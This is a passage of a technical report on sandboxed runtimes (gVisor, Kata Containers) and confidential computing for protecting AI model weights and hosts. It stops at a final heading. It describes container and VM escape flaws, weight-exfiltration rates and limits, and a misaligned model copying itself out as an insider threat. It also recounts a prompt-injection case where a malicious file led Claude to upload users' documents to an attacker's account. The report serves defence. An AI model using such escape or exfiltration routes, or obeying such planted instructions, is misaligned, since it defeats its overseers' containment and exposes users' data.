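# Runtime isolation for high-risk AI workloads: gVisor, Kata Containers and confidential computing

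## What is being protected, and from whom

Runtime isolation means running a program so that an attack on one part of a computer cannot spread to the rest. For AI systems, the term covers two kinds of technology. Sandboxed runtimes, such as gVisor and Kata Containers, isolate a program so that it cannot harm the machine it runs on. Confidential computing protects the program instead, using features built into AMD and Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs to keep the machine, and the people who run it, from reading or altering the program and its data. For AI companies, the data most worth stealing is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

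In this report, the host is the physical server together with the operating system, hypervisor and firmware that run it. The operator is the party that controls the host, such as a cloud provider or a customer running its own data centre.

### Containers, kernels and virtual machines

To open a file or send a network packet, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel carries out the request with full privileges over the machine. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) describes the Linux kernel on an ordinary computer as having access to the user's other files, the browser history and the network. A program that can exploit the kernel therefore gains access to all of these.

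A container is a group of processes to which the kernel shows a restricted view of the system. The processes see their own file tree and network interfaces, the kernel caps their share of processor time and memory, and filters can block some system calls. Containers start quickly and add little overhead, so operators run many of them on one server. But they all call the same kernel, which also enforces their restrictions, so according to the introduction to gVisor, a containerized workload is one system call away from compromising the host.

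A flaw published in September 2026 shows how a kernel bug within reach of one container endangers every container on the host. Programs on the same machine can pass open files to one another through local sockets, and the kernel periodically clears away sockets that are no longer in use. An attacker who closes sockets at the right moment during this clean-up can make the kernel free a piece of memory but keep a pointer to it. At the next clean-up, the kernel follows that pointer into memory whose contents the attacker may by then control. The security firm DepthFirst built a working exploit that takes an unprivileged process inside a container to root (full administrator rights) on the host, where it can read the files and memory of every other container. Whittaker (2026), in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*, notes that common container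 settings leave these sockets reachable because ordinary software depends on them. Kernel developers had fixed the bug on 6 August, but Ubuntu's current long-term release still lacked the fix when the exploit came out on 22 September. At that point, nobody had confirmed a real attack.

Other kernel flaws also let attackers escape from containers. In July, researchers at Nebula Security had disclosed GhostLock, as Krčmář reported in *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota*. SCTPhantom followed in August. It had been in the kernel unnoticed for 18 years, according to Antipov (2026) in *18 лет в ядре Linux*.

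A hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware among virtual machines, gives each one what looks like a complete computer, on which it runs its own kernel. An attacker who compromises that kernel controls only that virtual machine. To get out of it, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the host software that handles the virtual machine's disk and network traffic.

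In October 2026 Paulos Yibelo of the firm pwn.ai demonstrated such a flaw in the live sandbox service of Vercel, a cloud company that runs each customer's code in a separate small virtual machine. He showed that specially built network packets, sent from inside a virtual machine, could carry back pieces of the host's memory. The bug, PwnEscape, was in the host kernel's networking code, which processed the packets after they left the virtual machine. The barrier around the virtual machine itself held. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), each packet leaked about 32 bytes, and Yibelo also took over a host completely, though only on his own test machines. Copying a large model this way would be slow, but 32 bytes is enough to hold a 256-bit encryption key. Yibelo's main reasoning tool in the search was an AI model,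 GPT-5.6 Sol, so AI models can help find flaws in the kind of sandbox used to contain them.

### Two opposite threat models

A threat model defines who the attacker is and what the attacker can already do. Sandboxed runtimes and confidential computing start from opposite threat models.

A sandbox is designed to protect the host from attack by the workload. The workload may be code that an AI model has just written and no person has read. It may be an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by issuing commands, which a malicious web page can misdirect. It may also be a model file from an unknown source, since some file formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including a prompt that triggers code execution. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart,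 Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat. In all these cases, the defender trusts the host but not the workload. gVisor's *Security Model* describes its aim as additional defence against untrusted code that exploits kernel bugs.

Confidential computing is meant to protect a workload from its host. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, notes that on a normal server the operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider's administrative tools can all read a program's memory. So can an employee of the operator with the right password, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. A technician at the rack can bypass the software by attaching a device to the wiring. The same explainer describes a 2025 design by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs that assumes attackers completely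 control every machine in the system, including the hosts of the protected workloads. That assumption is reasonable for a rented server in a country whose government can compel the staff, though it may seem extreme for a company's own data centre.

Confidential computing runs a workload in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the processor shields from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX do this for a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential VM. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU. The table shows which attacker each technology is claimed to stop, but not how well those claims hold up.

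| Attacker | gVisor, Kata Containers | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX | NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile code in the workload, attacking the host | Yes | Only as far as any virtual machine does | No |
| Operator's staff, or an intruder in the hypervisor | No | Yes, for CPU memory | Yes, for GPU memory and transfers to it |
| Technician with access to the hardware | No | In part: the memory modules hold encrypted data | Outside the threat model |
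| Thief using the workload's own network connection | No | No | No |

The first two rows are nearly opposites, which is why this report treats the two families together. An AI company that runs agent-written code beside its weights on a rented server faces both attackers, and protection against one does not stop the other. gVisor's project page warns against confusing it with tools that harden containers against external threats or limit what a service may access.

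### The path of the weights through a server

The weights of a large language model pass through four places before the model can answer anything, and on an ordinary server they are readable in most of them:

1. On disk the file is normally encrypted. A thief who takes the disk without the key gets nothing.
2. In CPU memory the weights are readable. The server has decrypted the file, and the operating system, the hypervisor and the operator's tools can copy it.
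3. On the PCIe bus, the connection between the processor and its GPUs, the weights travel in readable form, open to a device that taps the connection.
4. In GPU memory the weights are readable again, and they stay there for as long as the model is in service. The driver software on the host controls the GPU and can copy data back out.

A TEE that covers only the CPU thus protects the weights on their way to the GPU but not on the GPU itself, where they spend most of their time. That is the argument for extending protection to the GPU. According to elsiejang1, the first GPU that could do this was NVIDIA's H100, in July 2023. The H100 protects its memory with access control but does not encrypt the contents while they are in use. Any design of this kind leaves some data exposed, because the arithmetic units need the actual numbers. As Thiergart and colleagues observe, sensitive data must exist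 unencrypted during computation, which makes the compute cores themselves a target for physical attack.

A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 400 GB of weights, or 3,200 gigabits. A thief could copy them in about 53 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, or in 32 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre.

A model that serves users must be able to send data out. An attacker who controls the serving program, through a bug in it or a poisoned software library, can send the weights out over the same connection as the answers. A sandbox does not stop this, because the program is allowed to use that connection. A confidential VM does not stop it either, because the serving program runs inside the protected region, where the weights are readable by design. gVisor's security documentation says more generally, "A sandbox is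 not a substitute for a secure architecture".

Limiting how much data can leave does help. RAND proposes enforcing a limit in hardware, for example with low-bandwidth cables, so that a year's outgoing traffic totals no more than a set fraction of the size of the weights, such as 5 percent. For the 400 GB model, this allows 20 GB a year, an average of about 5 kilobits per second, and a full copy would take twenty years. At roughly four bytes of text per token (the word fragments in which language models write), 20 GB a year is about 160 tokens a second for all users together. That might be enough for a research group, but a public chat service would at least have to compress its output or loosen the cap. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful, with little effect on legitimate use, while others called them both ineffective and harmful.

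Thiergart and colleagues adopt the idea for the most sensitive systems and treat the cap as the last line of defence, because it works even if nobody notices the theft. They note that it assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. One of their suggestions for saving bandwidth is to remove a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves.

### Memory encryption, measurement and attestation

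A confidential VM is based on memory encryption. The processor encrypts data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that stays inside the chip. A hypervisor that reads the VM's memory should get only encrypted bytes.

The owner of the weights usually cannot see the server, so a dishonest operator could start an ordinary virtual machine, call it confidential and wait for the weights to arrive. Attestation is designed to prevent this. While the virtual machine starts, the hardware and firmware take a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software being loaded, which changes completely if even one byte of the software changes. The chip puts the measurement into an attestation report, along with its own identity and firmware version, and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

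Two services act on the report. A verifier checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with a list of expected values. A key broker releases the key to the encrypted weights only to a workload whose attestation satisfies the broker's policy. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) build a small version of this system. They place an encrypted model for analysing sample health data in an Intel TDX virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud. The model cannot be used until the virtual machine has passed attestation and received the key.

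Bartock and colleagues allow either the customer or an outside service to run the verifier. If the host's operator ran it, the customer would again have to trust the operator's word.

The signed statement also describes only what the machine loaded at the start. A serving program with a serious bug still has a valid measurement, and that measurement stays the same if an attacker exploits the bug an hour later. A hash also can't show that the software was harmless in the first place; somebody has to read the code. The NIST draft repeatedly adds that the protection holds "under normal operation" or on a patched platform, and an attacker will try to break those conditions.

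### RAND's security levels

Much of the discussion about protecting weights uses the scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviews with some thirty experts. Each security level (SL) takes its definition from the attacker whom a system at that level can probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs, and attackers who try every system they can find.
- SL2: professional attackers making an opportunistic attempt of moderate effort.
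- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of which the top countries can each mount more than a hundred a year.
- SL5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged this level out of reach in 2024.

Confidential computing first appears at SL4, with three conditions. The TEE must include protection against physical attack. The weights must be encrypted with a key that is generated inside the TEE and stored nowhere else. The TEE may run only signed code that has been specified and audited in advance and that outputs only the model's response. RAND added that GPU implementations at the time did not meet the requirement on physical attack, and that the technology was "nascent" and not ready for production. It also reported that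 its experts overwhelmingly agreed this was the strategic next step.

Meeting these conditions takes more than switching on a feature. RAND's rule about code is meant to prevent theft through the workload's own connection. Attestation can prove which code the machine loaded, but the audit has to establish that the code cannot leak. Read strictly, the rule about keys seems to exclude the arrangement in the NIST draft, where a key management service outside the TEE holds the key before the broker releases it. RAND does not discuss whether running that service in its own TEE would satisfy the rule.

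RAND's security levels for model weights have not changed since 2024. A revision in June of that year only added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and extended an appendix. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and five new levels, and does not change the older scale. A reference entry in another newer RAND guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is a weaker source. It repeats a claim by a company that stores digital assets that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which is hard to reconcile with RAND's own 2024 warning about GPUs.

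The most direct successor to RAND's work is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The task force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from the leading AI companies, aims to make the top security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection and specifies accelerators that can shut out the host on their own. Current products fall short of this standard. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, memory isolation and code verification still depend on a TEE in the CPU, and commercial threat models still exclude physical attacks.

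## gVisor: a second kernel in user space, and its use at Tencent

gVisor puts a second kernel between a container and the kernel of the host. This second kernel is an ordinary program and runs in user space, the unprivileged part of the system where applications run. Programs in the container make their system calls to it instead of to the host's kernel. Google released gVisor as open source in 2018, and in October 2026 the gVisor project announced its donation to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation.

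To use gVisor, an operator replaces runc, the program that normally starts containers, with gVisor's equivalent, runsc. On Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many servers, the operator does this by adding one field to a configuration file, as Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* shows.

### One system call, step by step

When a script in an ordinary container uses the system call getpid to get its process ID, the host's kernel looks up the ID and returns it. gVisor has to intercept the call before the host's kernel handles it, and has two main mechanisms for this, called platforms.

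The default platform, systrap, intercepts system calls with seccomp, a Linux feature that most software uses to block forbidden calls. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, when the script makes a system call, the host's kernel sends the calling thread a signal instead of carrying out the call. A small signal handler supplied by gVisor, called the "stub" in *The systrap platform*, receives the signal and passes the request to gVisor's kernel. The other platform, KVM, intercepts calls with the processor's virtualization features, but it does not emulate hardware or boot a second Linux kernel. KVM is generally faster on a physical server, and systrap is often faster inside a virtual machine.

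The request then reaches the Sentry, gVisor's kernel. The Sentry reimplements Linux in the programming language Go, with its own memory management, file systems, network stack and process table. For getpid, it finds the process ID in its own table and returns it without calling the host.

Other requests need the host. If the script reads from a pipe before another process in the sandbox has written to it, the Sentry has to wait. According to the gVisor project, the Sentry may then use the host's futex call, which can put a thread to sleep. The script does not choose that call or its arguments. gVisor passes no ordinary system call straight through to the host, so any Linux feature the Sentry lacks is unavailable in the sandbox.

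A separate process on the host, the Gofer, manages the container's files. When the script opens a file, the Sentry sends a request to the Gofer over a socket. The Gofer returns a file descriptor, a handle through which the Sentry can read and write directly. The Sentry starts with an empty view of the host's file system and cannot open host files unless a setting called directfs is on. It builds network packets itself and exchanges them with a virtual network card.

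### How two kernels reduce the attack surface

A system's attack surface is everything a hostile program can interact with. In an ordinary container, that includes most of the host kernel's system calls. Under gVisor, the program can call only the Sentry, and a seccomp filter limits which host system calls the Sentry can make. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products on one server and found that this filter allowed 84 system calls. Docker's default filter allows an ordinary container 361. Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' code in gVisor, puts the Sentry's number at roughly 68, so the exact number probably depends on version and settings.

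The list leaves out calls that start programs or open network connections. A script in the sandbox can still do both, because the Sentry implements those calls itself. In one test, Andronchik and Lokhmakov loaded two Python data libraries a hundred times. The Sentry made 1.3 million calls to the host but used only 41 kinds of call, while the ordinary container used 62.

To break out, an attacker normally must exploit the Sentry and then a flaw in the host kernel that the remaining calls can reach. The two kernels share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to work on both. Go also prevents most of the memory errors exploited in kernels written in C. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* therefore treats an exploit of the Sentry alone as a notable bug but not an escape. DepthFirst's socket exploit needs the host kernel's local sockets, but inside gVisor the Sentry should provide local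 sockets itself.

A virtual machine has to boot a complete Linux system and usually reserves memory in advance, while a gVisor sandbox takes memory from the host and returns it as needed. The security comparison is less clear, and gVisor's documentation does not claim that either design is always safer. A virtual machine needs emulated devices, and according to the documentation, the code for these can be more complex than a simple system call and just as exploitable. gVisor exposes a short list of host system calls instead.

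Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried to measure the difference with 14 features that attackers have used in past kernel exploits or container escapes. Five were reachable under gVisor, seven in a product based on Firecracker (a program that runs small virtual machines) and eleven in a product based on runc. The runc figure overstates the weakness of ordinary containers, because that product ran them in privileged mode, with Docker's filter off. "Reachable" means only that a kernel accepted the request, and inside a sandbox that kernel may be the sandbox's own.

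### What remains exposed

gVisor does not conceal everything about the host from the workload. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found two leaks among 28 checks: a sandboxed program could read the server's total memory and the product name in its firmware. On a rented server the product name can reveal the cloud provider. The ordinary container leaked ten such facts.

An attacker in one sandbox can also use timing to learn about other sandboxes on the same host. Linux keeps recently read file contents in memory, in the page cache, and containers started from the same image share those copies. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how long reads of selected files took. A fast read suggests that another workload has used the file recently. This timing signal persisted under gVisor with both systrap and KVM, because the Sentry's file handling does not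 create private copies of the underlying files. In a case study of a WordPress site and its database, the timings were enough to tell several user and administrator actions apart. This reveals much less than reading the data would, but an AI company that starts thousands of sandboxes from one image has the kind of sharing the attack needs. Dedicated disks, or reads that bypass the page cache, weakened or removed the signal.

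gVisor leaves attacks on the processor itself, such as Spectre, to the host. It also leaves the host's own packet handling in place. PwnEscape, the bug that leaked host memory from Vercel's sandboxes, was in code of this kind.

Some settings reduce gVisor's protection. For faster networking, an operator can let a sandbox use the host's network stack, but gVisor (2020) warned that this gave the Sentry access to 15 more system calls, including some that create new file descriptors.

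### GPU support and NVIDIA's driver

A program controls a GPU by opening device files and sending commands to the driver through a system call named ioctl. gVisor's nvproxy component forwards these commands to NVIDIA's driver, which runs partly inside the host's kernel, rather than reimplementing the driver. This makes GPU access the main exception to the rule that system calls stop at the Sentry.

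gVisor's *GPU Support* describes the path. nvproxy copies a command's parameters from the program's memory into the Sentry, translates any pointers and file descriptors among them, and makes the corresponding call to the host's driver. It does not check what the command will do. The sandbox sees only the main control device, the device for managing GPU memory and one device for each GPU. nvproxy also forwards only commands on a fixed list, which developers compiled by running many GPU programs and noting what they used. By default the list covers computation and basic utilities; graphics and video need an extra setting.

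The lists depend on the driver version because NVIDIA may change the layout of its commands between releases. runsc therefore accepts only driver versions for which it has lists. An operator who needs a new driver to fix a security flaw may have to update gVisor as well.

nvproxy's filter blocks attacks on flaws in commands it does not support, but a hostile program can still reach flaws in supported commands through gVisor. nvproxy also does not validate the memory regions that the GPU reads and writes directly. NVIDIA's driver therefore remains in the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the original design proposal, lists isolation beyond what the driver and hardware provide as a non-goal.

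If an AI company loads a model file from an unknown source, gVisor still blocks attacks on most of the kernel. How well it protects the host also depends on its settings. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three AI agents and the models behind them in gVisor on a machine with eight NVIDIA L4 GPUs. Their demonstration allows every supported driver capability and lets sandboxes use local sockets on the host, so it exposes more than a default installation would.

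### Tencent's comparison

The Chinese technology company Tencent uses gVisor for a form of reinforcement learning in which a model practises on real software projects. The model runs commands, edits code and gets a reward if the project's tests pass. Every attempt needs a sandbox. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that the company starts millions of sandboxes a day. They write that small virtual machines would have required physical servers, while gVisor runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines and costs less.

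Compatibility matters a great deal in this setting, because a model loses a reward it should have received if its correct solution fails only due to differences between the Sentry and Linux. The three engineers therefore ran 74,379 test cases from ten coding datasets under both runc and gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% under runc and initially 85.18% under gVisor, a difference of about 1,200 cases. After fixes, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%. Roughly 13% of cases failed under either runtime, mostly because of unreliable tests, incomplete build environments or faults in the datasets.

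AI agents did much of the diagnosis. They read the logs and source code of cases that failed only under gVisor and proposed causes, which engineers then reviewed. A few projects accounted for many of the failures, so one repair could fix hundreds of cases. In syncthing, a file synchronization program, 16 tests failed because the Sentry lacked a system call for copying part of a file. Another test failed because the Sentry sent no notification when a program emptied a file. Tencent has contributed more than ten fixes to gVisor.

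The most striking bug involved tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open and that many agents use. Engineers found it because of unusually high load on the cluster, not a failed test. In each agent's container, tmux was using 96.6% of a processor core under gVisor and practically nothing under runc. The fault was in gVisor's version of poll, a system call that lets a program wait for activity on a list of open files. The program lists the events to wait for in one field, and Linux reports the events that occurred in another. gVisor changed the first field as well, which caused a library that tmux relies on to leave closed files in its list. Every later poll then returned immediately with an error instead of waiting, so tmux called it in an endless loop. After the fix, tmux's processor use fell to 0%.

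Other failures came from race conditions, bugs that appear only when operations happen in a particular order. In one Android project, the build tool Gradle deleted a directory while another part of the build was still writing to it. The build often failed under gVisor, but it also failed in five of seven runs under runc. gVisor's slower system calls made the existing bug more likely to appear. Running the deletion and the tests as separate commands fixed it. CMake, another build tool, has a similar race condition between checking whether a file has changed and copying it.

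The near-equal totals hide some differences. The table shows the seven datasets on which the pass rates still differed after the fixes.

| Dataset | Cases | runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 90.15% | 90.97% | 90.97% |
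| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |

By these percentages, gVisor was about 90 cases behind runc across three datasets and about 185 ahead across four. gVisor is unlikely to run Linux software better than Linux does, so unreliable tests are a more plausible explanation for its lead. The same noise could hide remaining faults in gVisor, as could gains and losses that cancel out within a dataset. Scores on Multi-SWE-RL were low because Tencent had not finished adapting its test system to that dataset.

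Tencent's result is good evidence that gVisor can run a wide range of real software correctly. It doesn't measure speed or security, since it is a pass rate and none of the test cases tried to break out of the sandbox. The comparison also left out GPU work. Even for ordinary programs, gVisor's *Applications* warns that there will always be missing features and bugs, and that the only real way to know whether a program works is to try it.

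### Costs

gVisor's overhead depends mainly on how often a program needs the kernel. A long calculation makes few system calls and runs at normal speed, but a build that opens thousands of small files runs more slowly because gVisor intercepts each call. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, calls interception one of the most fundamental performance problems of gVisor's design.

*SysComb* (2026), a study of system call filtering, found that a getpid call took 166 nanoseconds on plain Linux. It took 2,658 to 12,019 nanoseconds, or 16 to 72 times as long, with methods that hand each call to a monitoring program in user space. The slowest method was ptrace, a debugging feature that gVisor used by default until it switched to systrap in mid-2023. The study did not test gVisor itself, and getpid is an extreme case because the kernel does almost no work for it. A few extra microseconds hardly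 matter for a call that waits for a disk or a distant server.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added an overhead of about 20 to 40% to sequential file reads and 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection. The delay made little difference because the agents spent most of their time waiting for a model to answer, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. It would slow software builds and data processing more.

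gVisor also slows memory-heavy programs. In *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), its baseline performance in a memory benchmark was lower than runc's because it translates addresses twice, from the application to the Sentry and from the Sentry to the host. It slowed further as other workloads competed for the same lock in the host's memory allocator. Firecracker's virtual machines avoided this slowdown because they had already obtained their memory from the host.

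There is little evidence on how much gVisor slows GPU work. The project's guide describes the overhead as negligible but gives no figures. That is plausible for a large model, because most of the computation runs on the GPU after nvproxy has forwarded the commands. A program that sends many short commands might slow down more.

Starting sandboxes has become faster. gVisor can save a running sandbox to disk, including its memory and open files, and restore it later or on another machine. In tests that the gVisor project published in November 2026, restoring a 2 GiB sandbox from a slow disk took 939 milliseconds, down from 5,106. When the saved data was already in the host's page cache, restoring took 71 milliseconds.

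### Published vulnerabilities

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted three publicly known flaws (CVEs) in gVisor in the two years to 20 May 2026, none of which allowed an escape. Two leaked information about the host, and one of these, found by academic researchers, exposed the host's local network address and an identifier that changed only when the host restarted. The third was a mistake in file permissions. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2025-2713*, it gave unprivileged users access to restricted files because a process started with permissions similar to an administrator's and kept them until it first created another process. The only recorded escape dates from 2018, when a gap in the Sentry's filter let a workload rename files on the host.

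Over the same two years, runc had four CVEs, all of them escapes, and Firecracker had two that crossed or could have crossed the boundary to the host. The Linux kernel had about 3,500. A program inside gVisor could not reach most of the kernel CVEs, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov count Copy Fail, a kernel flaw from 2026, among the unreachable ones.

gVisor's low CVE count is encouraging, but it is low partly because the project normally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws that cross the sandbox boundary. A serious bug in the Sentry may therefore never get one. A lack of scrutiny seems less likely to explain the low count, because gVisor undergoes continuous fuzzing, which feeds software malformed input to find bugs.

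### Who uses it, and what it hides from the operator

Several AI companies use gVisor to run code that their models write. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a gVisor container for each session in which Claude runs code on claude.ai. OpenAI uses gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks", including code execution, according to gVisor's list of users. In 2026, the blogger pncnmnp asked ChatGPT's code container for its kernel log and got gVisor's start-up messages. The list also includes Google, Snowflake and Northflank. Northflank uses gVisor for GPU workloads on servers that do not support nested virtual machines.

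Anthropic reports that gVisor has been dependable and that the company's worst incident began in software it had written itself. In that incident, which involved Claude Cowork, a product that uses a virtual machine, a malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload a user's documents to Anthropic's own service with the attacker's access key. Anthropic's network filter let the documents through because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented the upload.

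gVisor hides nothing from the operator. The Sentry and the programs inside it are ordinary software on the host, so any model weights they hold are as readable as on an unprotected server. The project's vulnerability policy excludes attackers with full control of the host, on the grounds that they can already defeat every layer of the sandbox.

gVisor attests nothing either. It produces no signed measurement, so a remote customer has no proof that it is running. The start-up messages that pncnmnp saw are jokes that the Sentry generates when a program asks for the kernel log, and a dishonest operator could make an ordinary container print the same lines. An operator can run gVisor inside a virtual machine, in principle even a confidential one, but the protection from the host, and the attestation, would then come from the confidential VM.

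## Kata Containers: a virtual machine for each workload, tested against a kernel flaw

Kata Containers, another open-source sandboxed runtime, runs each workload in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. It relies on the processor's virtualization features to isolate that kernel from the host's. Because the guest kernel is real Linux, programs should behave as they do on ordinary Linux, without the emulation gaps that Tencent's engineers had to fix in gVisor. The drawback is that every workload has to boot a virtual machine.

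### From pod to virtual machine

Kubernetes groups containers into pods, whose containers run on the same server and share a network address. To run a pod under Kata, an operator sets the same configuration field that selects gVisor, as Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* shows. Kubernetes then passes the pod to Kata's runtime, a process on the host known as the shim, and the pod starts in four steps:

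1. The shim launches a virtual machine monitor (VMM), an ordinary program on the host. The VMM creates the virtual machine through KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that acts as a hypervisor, and supplies virtual devices such as a disk and a network card.
2. The virtual machine boots a trimmed Linux kernel from a small system image. According to Kata Containers' *Guest assets*, this image is unrelated to the one the user chose for the container, and the two can contain different Linux distributions.
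3. A supervisor program, the Kata agent, starts inside the guest and takes instructions from the shim over a private socket.
4. The Kata agent creates the container inside the guest, using the same kernel features that restrict an ordinary container, and runs the workload's command.

All containers in a pod share one virtual machine and one guest kernel, so Kata isolates pods from each other more strongly than it isolates containers within a pod.

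The host unpacks the container's image, and Kata usually shares the files with the guest through a file system called virtiofs. When a program in the guest opens a file, the guest kernel sends a request to virtiofsd, a process on the host, which opens the file on the guest's behalf. Kata can also attach the files as a virtual disk.

Operators can choose among four VMMs. The table uses the comparison in Kata Containers' documentation, whose last column is the project's own rating, not a measurement.

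| VMM | Language | Shared file system | Device passthrough | Memory and processor overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU | C | Yes | Yes | Medium |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Rust | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Firecracker | Rust | No | No | Lowest |
| Dragonball | Rust | Yes | Yes | Lowest |

Dragonball, which Alibaba and Ant Group contributed, became the default VMM in July 2026, when the project also replaced its main runtime with one written in Rust. *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime* (Vancsa, 2026) lists support for NVIDIA GPUs only with QEMU. An AI workload that needs a GPU therefore runs on QEMU, which emulates more hardware than the other VMMs and is written in a language that does not prevent memory errors.

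Kata gives a pod a GPU by passthrough, which assigns the whole device to the virtual machine. The host first detaches the GPU from its usual driver and binds it to VFIO, a Linux framework that lets a virtual machine control a physical device. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* lists a component that automates this. A hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts which parts of memory the GPU can access. QEMU then presents the GPU to the guest, and the Kata agent attaches it to the right container using labels from the shim, as Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes.

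Under gVisor, NVIDIA's driver runs in the host's kernel, but with passthrough it runs in the guest's, so a flaw in the driver should give an attacker control of only one virtual machine. But the guest controls real hardware, and according to Kata's threat model, gaps in the handling of passthrough could still expose the host.

### What an attacker has to break

To reach the host, an attacker who has taken over the guest kernel still needs a flaw in KVM, the VMM's virtual devices, virtiofsd or the host kernel code that serves the virtual machine.

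The Kata Containers threat model, archived in 2021, describes virtual devices that run in the host's kernel as riskier than those in user space, because an exploit would already have the kernel's privileges. At the time, Kata's default setup with QEMU handled network traffic in the host's kernel for speed. PwnEscape, the flaw in Vercel's sandboxes, was also in virtual device code that runs in the host's kernel.

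Three Kata flaws published in 2026 let an attacker take over the host completely or access all its files. The flaws were in the software and settings that connect the virtual machine to the host, and an attacker could exploit them without breaking KVM or the VMM.

The most serious flaw for code written by an AI agent was CVE-2026-47243. Kata's threat model relied on virtiofsd to confine itself to the shared directory and filter its own system calls, but the Rust runtime started it as root with both protections switched off. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) describes how a program with root access in the guest could send requests straight to virtiofsd, create links elsewhere on the host and eventually run code there as root. The attack worked with both QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026). Kata 3.31.0 fixed the flaw. Rust's protection against memory errors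 didn't prevent it because the fault was in how Kata configured the process.

An attacker needed permission to create pods to exploit the other two flaws. Kubernetes users can attach settings called annotations to a pod, and Kata accepted some unsafe ones. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), one annotation let a user pass extra options to virtiofsd and make it share the host's entire file system with the guest. Kata accepted this annotation by default until version 3.31.0.

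Another annotation set which configuration file Kata read. That file determines which programs Kata runs as root, so a user who could place a file on the host, or point to a suitable one already there, could run code of their choice. The maintainers' warning, published in *Vulnerability in Kata Containers runtimes* (Solar Designer, 2026), lists versions up to 3.32.0 as affected. Version 4.0.0 fixed the flaw, and administrators can also reject pods that use this annotation. An AI agent confined to its own pod should not be able to set annotations, but customers of a shared cluster often can.

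GitLab's *CVE-2026-24834* (2026) reports a fourth flaw, which let a container running with Cloud Hypervisor modify the system files of its guest virtual machine and become root there, apparently without endangering the host. Root access in the guest is still useful to an attacker, since CVE-2026-47243 turned it into root access on the host.

The pattern predates 2026. Cloud Native Now's *Kata Container Security is Good, but There's an Achilles Heel* describes how the researcher Avrahami chained several flaws to break out of Kata and run code on the host.

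VMMs also have vulnerabilities. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* cites CVE-2026-5747 in Firecracker and argues that increasingly capable AI models will keep finding flaws in emulated devices. Edera has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a competing product without such devices. The prediction is still plausible, since an AI model helped find PwnEscape.

### Copy Fail and the shared page cache

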